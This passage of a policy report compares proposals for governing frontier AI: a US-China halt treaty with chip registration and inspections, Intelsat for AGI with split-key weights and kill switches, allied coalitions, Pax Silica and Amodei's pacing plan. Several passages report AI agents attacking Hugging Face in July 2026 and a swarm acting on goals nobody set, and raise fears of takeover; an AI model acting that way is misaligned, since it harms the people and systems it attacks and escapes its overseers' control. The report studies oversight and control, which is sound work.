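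Inspections are a bigger weakness. A "challenge inspection", a visit to a suspected site at 24 hours' notice, also needs the consent of both Council members. If China suspected a hidden data centre in Nevada, the United States could vote to block the visit. Under the earlier draft, a majority of the fifteen Council members could have ordered it. Two governments may settle a question faster than fifteen, but only if they agree, so the argument from speed is weakest for disputes between them, which matter most.

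Under the draft, neither government would have to rely on the Council. Each would check the other with its own satellites and intelligence services, and the technical body would give both governments everything it collected. Each could also act alone against a violation. This would give both a reason to allow inspections, because refusing one would look like an admission of guilt. But if that failed, they would be left with the threats they could have made without a treaty.

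### Finding the chips

Each member would have 120 days to register its clusters and move them into declared sites. New chips should be easier to track because very few factories make them. Scher guesses that about three plants worldwide produce all the main processors. Chips that people already own are harder to find, and some owners have good reasons to hide them.

The times in the table again assume that each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and runs at half that rate. The last column shows when Scher and colleagues expect the authorities to have registered clusters of each size.

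| H100s in one cluster | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Expected registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 weeks | 4 years | Year 2 |
| 100 | 2.3 days | 7.6 months | Day 100 |
| 1,000 | 5.6 hours | 23 days | Day 10 |
| 10,000 | 33 minutes | 2.3 days | Day 1 |
| 100,000 | 3.3 minutes | 5.6 hours | Day 1 |

The 120-day deadline looks unrealistic for the smallest clusters, which Scher and colleagues expect to take until the second year. But clusters of around 1,000 chips are a more serious problem. One H100 draws about as much power as an average American home, so a site with 10,000 of them is hard to hide. Scher and colleagues aren't sure inspectors could find 1,000, and think finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. Yet 1,000 hidden chips could finish a banned run in just over three weeks. By Epoch AI's median estimate of chip smuggling into China, a secret project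 there would need to keep only about one in 660 of the smuggled chips to have 1,000.

They reply that no single method has to catch everything. Investigators could compare sales records with declared chips, look for unexplained electricity use and interview the technicians who build data centres. Members would have to protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum, so China might shelter an American engineer who had reported a hidden site in the United States. They also argue that one run slightly above the limit would not produce a superintelligence. With 1,000 chips, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than six years. This argument is a good one as long as training a dangerous model takes far more than 10^24 FLOP.

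At declared sites, companies may keep running existing models and only new training is restricted, so inspectors must distinguish the two. Training requires groups of chips to exchange model updates constantly, while running a finished model requires far less traffic between groups. Inspectors could therefore replace the fast links between groups with slow ones, which would make large training runs impractical. The operator could also declare every job, and inspectors could rerun a small sample elsewhere and compare the results. Scher described this research as early-stage and warned that slow links would be less of an obstacle if developers got better at training across distant sites. If the technical body cannot tell what a site's chips are doing, the operator must switch them off.

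Inspectors could also learn too much, as Coe and Vaynman found in nuclear arms control. The draft requires access to runs above 10^22 that Chatham House thinks China cannot accept. The halt would make this access easier to accept, since any new models open to inspection would be small. The draft allows lighter checks with fewer foreign visitors at military and intelligence sites, but a government would be most likely to hide a project there.

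### Progress below the limit

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. Scher and colleagues estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. If this continued, the authorities would have to divide their limits by three every year to keep restricting the same capabilities. The chip limit would fall from 16 to about five after one year, and to a single H100 after two and a half. If the limits stayed the same, then in a little over four years an unmonitored run of 10^22 FLOP could produce a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train now. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

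Some of this has probably happened already. The draft set its threshold at 10^24 to suit the methods of mid-2025. If the threefold rate has held since then, a run of that size in late 2026 achieves about as much as a run of 4 × 10^24 did in mid-2025, and DeepSeek-R1 took roughly that much. A government that adopted the draft today would need a lower threshold to get the same protection.

This is the authors' reason for restricting research as well as training, which they say is normally a bad idea. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, and the technical body would track where they worked and place auditors from the two countries in some organisations. The most important group is fairly small. The authors estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 research staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier models. But a few people with ordinary computers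 could work on a new method without anyone noticing, and Scher called checking research one of the plan's weak points.

The draft also controls training much better than it controls use. In August 2025 its authors thought that existing models weren't obviously capable enough to advance AI research much. Once a model can do so, running it is also dangerous, and checking what a model is working on is much harder than checking whether someone is training a new one. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on an existing model, so a training ban that began the day before would not have stopped them. A treaty signed now would need stricter rules on use than the draft contains.

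Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse the centralised chips, the monitoring of training and the tracking of researchers. They argue that the present course carries a much greater risk of authoritarian rule, because a private company might build a superintelligence that obeys it, which would give one to ten people unrivalled power. Their safeguards against abuse are narrow legal authority, openness and control by more than one country.

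The comparison with an uncontrolled race is fair, but more countries could share control of the halt. The earlier draft had nearly the same inspections and fifteen Council seats. China, one of the two countries in charge under the later version, is a one-party state. Its officials could question researchers in other member countries, though the home government could supervise the interviews. When MIRI announced the draft, it promised further work on the threat of authoritarianism.

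### States that stay outside

According to Scher and colleagues, if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about others, someone else would probably reach the same point in a couple of years. The researchers don't claim to know how much longer it would then take to build a superintelligence.

Even so, MIRI argues the agreement can work before every country has joined, because a coalition that controls the chips can slow everyone else down. The chip supply chain depends on American designers, on TSMC in Taiwan and on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. South Korean and American companies dominate the market for the memory these chips use. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members, whose existing chips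 would wear out or become obsolete. Non-members could still rent computing power in member countries, where inspectors could check how they used it.

MIRI also expects countries outside the treaty to cause trouble in other ways. Researchers might move there, members might hide projects there, and companies there might undercut more careful rivals. In response, MIRI proposes giving members access to the coalition's computing clusters, offering poorer members technical help, and banning imports of AI services from countries that stay out. Citizens of member states could face arrest for doing banned research, even abroad.

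The argument is convincing for a country that has few chips. It is weaker in the early years, because the chips already outside the United States and China would remain useful for some time. MIRI accepts this and calls it vital that countries with very large numbers of chips join. Controlling the supply chain also requires Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, so the coalition needed is larger than the Council that would run it. These governments could demand seats in return for their help. Taiwan is the hardest case, because Beijing is very unlikely to accept it as a party. MIRI suggests following the nuclear precedent, in which Taiwan accepts inspections under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

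Leaving is much harder than joining. A member must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, place its large clusters and chipmaking equipment under Council-approved control or make them permanently unusable. The Council could probably enforce this against a small state. If China gave notice, it would still sit on the Council that decides what to do with its chips. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, but left them out of the draft.

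### Force against outsiders

Article XII of the draft allows members to take "Protective Actions" against anyone trying to build a superintelligence, including states that never joined. These can include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in an emergency, members must first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The attacker must publicly explain its purpose and what would end the operation, and must stop once the threat is gone. It may not annex territory or use the action to change a regime. Other members promise not to retaliate.

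The definitions make this power broader than it sounds. Under Article II, anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is assumed to be trying to build a superintelligence. A non-member that trained a new model the size of DeepSeek-R1 would meet that description, although it never agreed to the limits and might only be trying to build a better chatbot. An attack would still have to be necessary and proportionate, but the attacker would judge that first and the Council would review the action afterwards. Because the Council decides by consensus, it could not condemn either the United States or China without that country's own vote.

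Scher and colleagues reply that states already act this way, and that written conditions would make abuse less likely. They cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. They also think an explicit threat deters better than a vague one. Abecassis presents the whole agreement as a defensive military coalition, of the kind that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat. The legal basis is weaker than these precedents suggest. The draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack.

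Force would also be hard to use against a strong outsider. Sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme, as the authors acknowledge. If Russia stayed out and built a large data centre, an attack on it could start a nuclear war. The authors expect the permanent members of the Security Council to join only if it serves their interests, so Washington and Beijing would probably have to offer Moscow something valuable, perhaps a seat on the treaty's Council with its own veto.

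## A US-led coalition that builds AI together

A coalition of allies that stayed far enough ahead of Russia and China in AI would not need either country's consent to anything. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, proposed such a coalition, which he called an "entente", in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Democracies would secure the chip supply chain, scale up quickly, and keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from their adversaries. The resulting lead would give them military superiority. They would also offer to share the benefits of AI with countries that supported them, and Amodei hoped that the hold-outs would eventually become isolated enough to accept the same offer.

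Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, replied that month in *The Hopium Wars*. He objected that nobody knows how to control AI far more capable than people, so whoever builds it first loses along with everyone else. He called this a suicide race rather than an arms race, because the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. He wanted the United States and China each to ban uncontrollable systems at home, for their own protection, and to keep developing AI tools that people can control.

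The dispute is partly about how large the danger is and partly about what the rival would do. Suppose there is a one in three chance of losing control, whoever builds first. A government that expects its rival to build anyway faces that risk whether or not it builds, and would rather be in charge if things go well. But if the rival would stop if the government did, racing creates a risk that both could have avoided. Tegmark's argument therefore depends on Chinese leaders seeing the danger much as he does. Amodei's approach requires a lead long enough to use some of it for safety work, and by September 2026 he was calling for the whole industry to coordinate its pace.

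Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, had suggested a version with more rules in July 2024. His *Chips for Peace*, published by Lawfare, proposed that the United States and its allies regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits of safe AI with other countries, and coordinate export controls so that nobody outside the coalition could undercut the first two commitments. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's 1950s programme, which offered nuclear technology in return for promises of peaceful use. India's 1974 nuclear test showed how such a bargain can fail. AI may be easier to share safely, because a coalition that runs a model on its own servers can cut off a customer who misuses it. This would also make customers dependent on the coalition's goodwill, unlike the owner of a reactor.

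### The original Intelsat

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the Oxford research organisation Forethought, turns the idea of a coalition into a draft treaty for an organisation called Intelsat for AGI. The organisation would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and then superintelligence. AGI here means an AI system that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can, a higher bar than many writers set. The author presents the plan as unfinished and expects many of the details to be wrong.

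The original Intelsat began in August 1964, when the United States and a group of mostly Western countries agreed to own a global system of communications satellites together. Members had votes in proportion to their investment. Comsat, the company that held the American stake, started with 61 percent and also managed the system, but for important decisions it needed the support of other members with at least 12.5 percent of the votes.

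Permanent agreements replaced these temporary terms in 1973. They tied each member's share to its use of the system and capped any one member's vote at 40 percent. By the 1980s, the American share was about a quarter.

Intelsat is an encouraging precedent because a dominant country agreed to share control early and later gave up its majority. But the United States didn't risk much by doing so, because owning a telephone satellite doesn't let a country disarm a rival, and other countries could eventually build their own. Like Intelsat, the draft treaty starts with interim terms, and permanent ones must replace them within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. By then the United States could have held a majority in the world's most powerful technology for five years, and it would have far more to lose from a new agreement than Comsat did.

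### Nine founders and the rest

Forethought chose two kinds of founding member. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence through the Five Eyes arrangement. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to the chip supply chain. Taiwan is even more essential to it, but the plan leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later as an ordinary member. Taiwan could buy in under the name Chinese Taipei, perhaps at a discount in return for chip factories.

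Members would promise not to train any model with more than 10^27 FLOP without the project's permission. That limit is a thousand times higher than the one in MIRI's draft treaty. Members would also promise to accept checks that a permitted model could do little to automate AI research. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt.

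The larger runs are meant to produce a lead big enough to let the project slow down at the dangerous moments, even if only for a few months. The author accepts that this would bring AGI sooner but says the extra control is worth it. Tegmark's objection fully applies here, since the plan gives up time before AGI to gain time around its arrival. This trade is good only if researchers can learn much more about safety from nearly finished systems than from today's. The author thinks they can, because by then AI systems could do much of the safety research.

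A country that stays out would be "in good standing" if it has verifiably not trained above the limit without permission and has not attacked a member, for example through a cyberattack. It would receive part of the profits, the right to buy access to models that the project had opened to customers, and a fair share of any resources that AI made valuable. The project would also promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. A country not in good standing would get none of this and would lose all AI-related trade.

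Two of these terms are harsher than they look. The draft treaty gives only members the right to buy frontier chips (H100s or better), so a non-member that obeyed every rule would still have no right to buy chips that many countries can buy now. The promise about sovereignty covers only countries in good standing, so the others would have to assume that the project might use AI against them.

### Counting the votes

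Votes in Intelsat for AGI would be based on equity, the share of the project each party owns. The United States would have 52 percent, and the other eight founders would have 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would be reserved for countries in good standing. The remaining 23 percent would be sold in stages to other countries, companies and individuals, although only countries could vote.

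Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could pass them even if every other owner objected. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and, according to the plan's summary, the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. Major decisions include the choice of developer, the principles the AI must follow, when to deploy a model, when to release its weights, changes to the treaty and the enforcement of its rules.

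On a major decision, the United States would need this much support from others:

66.7% − 52% = 14.7%

The other eight founders hold 15 percent, so all nine together would barely reach the threshold. If the eight had equal shares of about 1.9 percent and one objected, the remaining founders would have 65.1 percent and would need votes from outside the group. The old Intelsat's requirement of 12.5 percent was slightly easier to meet.

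No coalition could pass a major decision against the United States, because everyone else together has only 48 percent. This includes enforcement decisions, so the United States could legally block any action against it for breaking the rules. Any four of the other founders could together block a major decision too, however small their shares, because the five remaining founders would be too few to pass it.

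The draft treaty lacks that protection. Its text requires two-thirds of the votes and does not mention the founders' agreement, so the United States and countries that had bought 15 percent of the equity could rewrite the treaty even if all eight other founders voted against it. If the United States wanted such partners, it might look to the Gulf states, which have money to invest. The founders would be foolish to sign a treaty that omits the second test in the summary.

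The American share also depends on which equity counts towards the total. Companies' equity carries no votes, the equity for sale has no owner at first, and the reserved equity may not carry votes either. The table shows the American share if only voting equity counts.

| Equity that votes | Total | US share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 100% | 52% |
| All except the reserved 10% | 90% | 57.8% |
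| All except the 23% for sale | 77% | 67.5% |
| Only the founders' equity | 67% | 77.6% |

In the last two cases, the United States has more than two-thirds of the votes by itself, and the project would probably begin in one of these cases. The founders' agreement, which the draft treaty leaves out, would then be the only check on a major decision. Counting silent shares in the total would instead make major decisions easier to block. If companies bought all of the 23 percent, only 77 percent could vote, and opponents with a little over 10 percent could block a major decision.

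### What India would get

Half of the reserved 10 percent would go to countries in equal amounts and half according to population. India has about 1.47 billion of the world's 8.3 billion people. If nearly every country were in good standing, its share would be

5% × (1.47 / 8.3) + 5% / 195 ≈ 0.9%

If China were excluded, India's share would rise to about 1.1 percent. So India, with more than a sixth of the world's people, would get about 1 percent of the equity, roughly half the average share of the founders other than the United States.

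The draft treaty is unclear about whether that 1 percent would carry a vote. It makes votes proportional to equity and explicitly denies them only to companies and individuals, which suggests that India could vote. But the more natural reading is that India would receive only the profits unless it joined, because the treaty lists influence over decisions as an additional benefit of membership.

India probably wouldn't get a seat on the board either. The plan gives one to each country with more than 1 percent of the investment, and reserved equity is a gift, so it probably wouldn't count. The draft treaty doesn't mention a board. India could join and buy a larger share, but Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and 1 percent of that is $10 billion.

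Small founders could face a similar problem. The plan does not say how the eight would divide their 15 percent. If they divided it by the size of their economies, New Zealand would have about 0.2 percent and no board seat. As one of the nine founders, though, its agreement could still decide whether a model was released, while India's could not. The author calls the founding group "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but defends it as possibly the only feasible alternative to control by one country.

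### Switches and split keys

The plan would restrain the United States through physical and technical controls as well as votes. Half of the project's computing power would be on American territory and the rest in other founding countries. Leaders of all the founding states would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The model's weights would be encrypted, with the pieces spread among the founders, and at least six founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them.

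One way to do this is Shamir's secret sharing, a standard method in cryptography. The secret key k becomes the first number in an equation whose other numbers are random:

f(x) = k + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Each founder receives one point on this equation's curve. Any six points are enough to work out the equation, and therefore k, but five give no information about k because, for every possible key, there is a curve that passes through all five. (In practice, the calculation uses whole numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock.) So the United States would need five other founders to unlock the weights, whatever its share of the votes.

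This works well for a stored model, but a model has to be decrypted to run, and the project's models are meant to run constantly. A government that seized an American data centre while the model was running might be able to copy the weights from the machines. Specialised hardware can make this harder, but it would have to withstand an attack by the country where it was installed. American engineers could also try to disconnect the kill switches, so the switches would be most useful if the other founders noticed a seizure within minutes.

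It is also uncertain who could use the switches. If any founder could shut down every data centre alone, New Zealand could do so despite having no veto over policy. The author suspects that the United States would refuse this, and offers a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. Allies could then reduce the project's computing power, but they could not stop an American government that had already obtained the model.

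### Why Washington might agree

The United States would benefit from such a project because other members would share the cost and send their best researchers, and American scientists who distrusted a purely national project might be more willing to join. Dutch and Japanese suppliers could also give the project priority for equipment. The allies could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines or sell them to China, close their markets to American AI, or start a rival project, as European countries did with Airbus when they didn't want to depend on Boeing.

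The author admits that governments would not come close to considering many of these threats today, but thinks that could change if leaders believed AGI was near, because they might expect to lose all their power if another country built it first. The threats also wouldn't need to be very credible, since the plan asks so little of the United States. Asking so little makes the plan more feasible but less able to achieve its main purpose. The author thinks most of the benefit comes from a monopoly on AGI development and from keeping the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. A 52 percent share helps with the monopoly, but preventing a dictatorship would depend on the founders' agreement, the split weights and the switches, which are the parts Washington has most reason to reject.

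Forethought compares the coalition with three alternatives. An American government project would be less bureaucratic and perhaps easier to keep secure, but it would place fewer limits on the United States. Regulated private companies would innovate more and concentrate power less, but they would race each other. A global project under the United Nations would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but it would require more concessions to authoritarian governments and risk deadlock in the Security Council. The author tentatively prefers the coalition but has become more hesitant about it, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI systems safe.

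### An allied project without votes

A second coalition plan gives allies no votes. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a public-private partnership of the US government, its democratic allies and the leading Western technology companies. The partnership would include Taiwan but not China, because a joint American-Chinese project seems to him "neither feasible nor desirable".

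He bases the plan on the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin builds with subcontractors from several countries. Partner governments fall into three tiers according to how much they pay, and their tier affects how much technology they receive and when they get their aircraft. In the AI version, the main computing clusters would be in the United States and American security agencies would guard them. Allies might use the models over a network, or licensed organisations in each country might receive the weights under strict controls.

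The partnership would begin with a pilot. Governments would agree in advance to buy the next generation of chips, since the current one would already have buyers, and then train one frontier model under demanding safety tests. If the pilot went well, they would pay for larger runs and eventually absorb the remaining private and national projects. Finally, they would seek agreements with adversaries.

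Belfield considers arrangements in which allies could vote, including one like the World Bank's, but thinks the United States would reject all of them for fear of deadlock or losing a vote. Allies could still object or leave, and he argues that this would be a real restraint because the United States would have to keep most of them more or less content. Preparing a surprise attack would also be harder with so many governments and companies involved. He ranks an allied project above a private and a national one on five of seven tests, including safety and legitimacy. It ranks second on security and last on feasibility.

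Allies' threat to leave is strongest at the beginning, when the project needs chips, money and researchers. Once a model exists on American machines, an ally that leaves can't take any of it. Belfield himself mentions the Manhattan Project, to which Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists, only for the United States to deny them the bomb after the war. He also doubts that East Asian allies could join a rival project if the United States threatened to stop defending them. Intelsat for AGI addresses this problem by splitting the model's weights, so the other founders would still hold something the United States needed after the model was finished.

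The two plans handle everyday decisions in nearly the same way: the American government decides, and its partners can complain. They differ on major decisions, for which Intelsat for AGI requires other founders' consent, at least according to its summary. The allied partnership is probably easier to start and easier for its leader to take over. All such plans face the question of whether a coalition can really restrain its strongest member.

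### A consortium open to more countries

The Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, would have a wider membership. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed it in 2023 as the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Member countries would ban all other work on such systems, but not on narrower AI, and would share the benefits equitably.

MAGIC would remove the difference between founders and customers, because countries that joined the ban would also share in the results. It would also remove the reason to race if the ban held everywhere. That condition is hard to meet, because a coalition of allies can begin with countries that already agree, whereas MAGIC needs the United States and China to give up their separate efforts and trust the same laboratory. The proposal sets aside the politics of getting there and the details of enforcement. It would also need to settle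 who runs the laboratory, since an institution with a worldwide monopoly on AGI comes very close to a singleton, however many governments belong to it.

### What governments have signed

The agreements governments have made so far are mostly about supplies and sales. The largest is Pax Silica, an American initiative covering minerals, energy, chips and AI infrastructure. According to the Washington think tank ITIF (2026), seven countries signed its founding declaration in December 2025 (the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel), and 25 participants had signed by August 2026. The European Commission announced on 25 June that the EU had joined (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

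Thirty-five countries signed a separate statement on AI that month. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that the statement commits them to policies that favour growth over strict regulation. This is close to the reverse of O'Keefe's bargain, in which allies were supposed to start by regulating their own developers. The supply controls have gone ahead without the safety rules that he meant them to support.

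On 15 November 2026 ten of the participants went further by signing the San Francisco Declaration. They were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the State Department's announcement, which describes a shared understanding of which technologies and infrastructure need protection. The Tribune's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* lists among these technologies whose theft could give an adversary a military advantage, and ports, energy networks and communications systems.

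The ten signatories resolved to set up working groups, with five proposed to cover pro-innovation policy, the adoption of AI in important sectors, supply chains, "safe harbors" and supply-chain security hubs, and the security and resilience of AI. None of the five would deal with jointly training a model or limiting what members may build. The signatories also reaffirmed that they would cooperate in enforcing their "respective policies", so each country keeps its own export rules.

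The membership differs a good deal from the proposed coalitions. Only five of the nine founding members proposed in Intelsat for AGI signed in San Francisco. Germany and the Netherlands did not, although The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) had listed both as members of Pax Silica in June. Canada, New Zealand and Taiwan were not on that list. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are hereditary monarchies with plenty of money and energy for data centres. Washington seems to be choosing partners for what they can add to the supply chain, so it would be wrong to call this group an alliance of democracies.

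"Club" is a better word for a US-led coalition that builds AI together. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that some observers already call Pax Silica a club because its insiders could control the chokepoints in chip production. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), from China's Science and Technology Daily, uses a similar phrase, an "exclusive small circle".

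The Quad, a group of the United States, Australia, India and Japan, has a programme called the Super Intelligence Accelerator. When the four leaders met in Manila on 17 November 2026, Trump said he wanted AI to be "dominated by nations that share our values", according to Republic World's *Trump Oultines 4 Quad Outcomes*. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Quad Leaders’ Summit Joint Press Release* (2026) describes a more modest aim for the accelerator, which is to coordinate and fund access to trusted AI, its deployment, and technical assistance across the Indo-Pacific.

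The Quad's foreign ministers had promised more than $85 million for this work, only part of it through the accelerator. Their statement did not specify each country's contribution or how they would allocate the money, according to The Tribune's *Quad unveils AI, minerals and maritime plans*. At 2025 prices, $85 million would buy about 2,700 H100s. At half capacity, those chips would take 23 years to do one training run at the 10^27 FLOP limit in the draft treaty for Intelsat for AGI. The programme may help countries in the region use AI, most likely American AI, but it would give them no part in building it.

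## Coordination among the leading developers

The governments in these coalitions have left most decisions about what to build to the developers, which have made joint promises since 2023. In September 2026 the heads of several of these companies said that the industry should slow down, and a group of firms that set a common pace would be a club.

### From a forum to an accord

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. Its members share safety research and try to agree on good practice. The Forum decides which companies count as frontier developers, and therefore who may join. It does not inspect its members, and one that ignores its advice risks little more than embarrassment.

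At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made a firmer promise. They included Mistral from France, Samsung from South Korea, Zhipu AI from China and the main American developers. Each agreed to publish a safety framework setting out which risks it considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. The frameworks were due before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had crossed them. Several missed the deadline and faced no penalty.

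In July 2026, the same month OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The letter bound no company, because employees can't commit their employers. On 12 September, Dario Amodei used the same phrase for his own plan, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the plan that day.

The White House accord followed on 29 September. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed it, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign, although Microsoft had helped found the Forum. The signatories promised to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and make an independent board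 committee responsible for the whole system of controls. They also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards.

The accord cannot be enforced in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". Its text, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, leaves open whether to turn the promises into law later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." None of the accord's four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not establish a common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own.

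### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing AI development for two reasons. AI had begun to help build its own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and the July attack had shown a large group of agents working together on things nobody had asked them to do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He did not want to halt training. He thought a delay would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Researchers could learn much more from the models of 2026, so he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

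His first step is for every frontier developer to admit a permanent team of outside evaluators, such as METR, a research organisation that investigated the July attack. The evaluators would have much the same access as employees, including to training, and would report incidents and check that the company followed its own rules. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The other two steps are mostly demands on other people, and Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) considers the first the most credible part of the plan because it requires developers to spend money and give up secrecy.

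By November, evaluators had started work at Anthropic. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* welcomes this but argues that, to protect their intellectual property, the developers have not given evaluators the full access they promised. Secrecy limited arms inspections in the same way.

Amodei compares the evaluators to government supervisors who work inside large banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish the banks. An evaluator who finds a problem at Anthropic can tell the public, which matters to a company about to sell shares, but cannot fine the company or stop a training run.

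The evaluators' independence is also in dispute. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* alleges that METR gets some of its funding from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, and that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. Even if those details are wrong, a company that picks its own evaluator can pick a lenient one. A government could prevent this by assigning the evaluators.

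The second step is for developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes possible limits. For example, if a model could break into software on its own at a certain success rate, its developer would have to pass particular alignment tests before developing it further. Companies could also limit the computing power they use for training, how they structure training runs, or their use of AI to improve AI. Amodei would prefer regulation covering every American frontier developer, including unwilling ones. But laws take time, so he wants the companies to start setting standards voluntarily, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

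The third step is cooperation with China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* lists the essay's four levels of agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One level in between is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei models on the SALT agreements on nuclear missiles. He also wants to keep China behind through export controls, better security, and action against unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

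The New Indian Express argues that these aims conflict, citing a game-theoretic model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of the model's outcomes, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. The laggard stops sprinting when it sees a catastrophe as worse than it had thought, and cutting its chip supply does not have that effect. If this is right, Amodei should put more effort into showing Beijing evidence of danger, yet his essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data. He could fairly answer that chip controls serve a different purpose, which is to give American companies time to slow down even if China never agrees to do the same.

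### Six weeks and fourteen days

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". But he outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing more generally.

Amodei also said that Anthropic had independently delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it got better at flagging misuse. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Google, meanwhile, had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October.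 A company that slows down alone can lose much of its lead, so Amodei wants slowing down to be mandatory for everyone.

Anthropic's most original measure is a 14-day waiting period. Staff must wait that long before using a newly trained, frontier-advancing model in research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. The wait would give staff time to study each model before using it to help build the next.

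The length makes a large difference. If each model must wait W days before it can help build its successor, a chain of models that each helped build the next can grow by at most

365 / W links a year

A 14-day wait allows at most 26 links in the chain a year, a 60-day wait six and a 90-day wait four. Training also takes time, so the real numbers would be lower. No developer is close to producing 26 generations of frontier models a year, so Anthropic's own rule hardly slows the chain at present. The proposed law might slow it if AI keeps speeding up the work. The exemption for safety research could weaken the law, because work that makes a model more reliable often makes it more capable too.

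### What a working agreement would need

An agreement on pace needs a measurable limit. A waiting period is easy to state in days, but someone has to decide when a model is finished and whether it advances the frontier. A company might use a half-trained version to help design the next model and say that the waiting period had not begun. Computing power is easier to count, but developers need less of it each year for the same result, and Amodei concedes that limits on inputs may be "gameable". Limits based on what a model can do avoid that problem but depend on good tests.

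Rivals also need a way to check whether a company is keeping to the limit. Satellites were enough for SALT, but they cannot distinguish training from ordinary use. Evaluators inside the company can, though they would need to know about every cluster it rents. They would also have to assure competitors that the company was complying without revealing how its models work, perhaps by reporting only a yes or no. Companies can agree on an evaluator more easily than governments can, because both sides can accept the same American one, whereas Washington and Beijing would struggle to find one they both trust.

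An agreement on release dates would be much easier to check than one on training, since anyone can see a release. Musk seemed to have something like this in mind when he said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. But an agreement on releases would not limit recursive self-improvement, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

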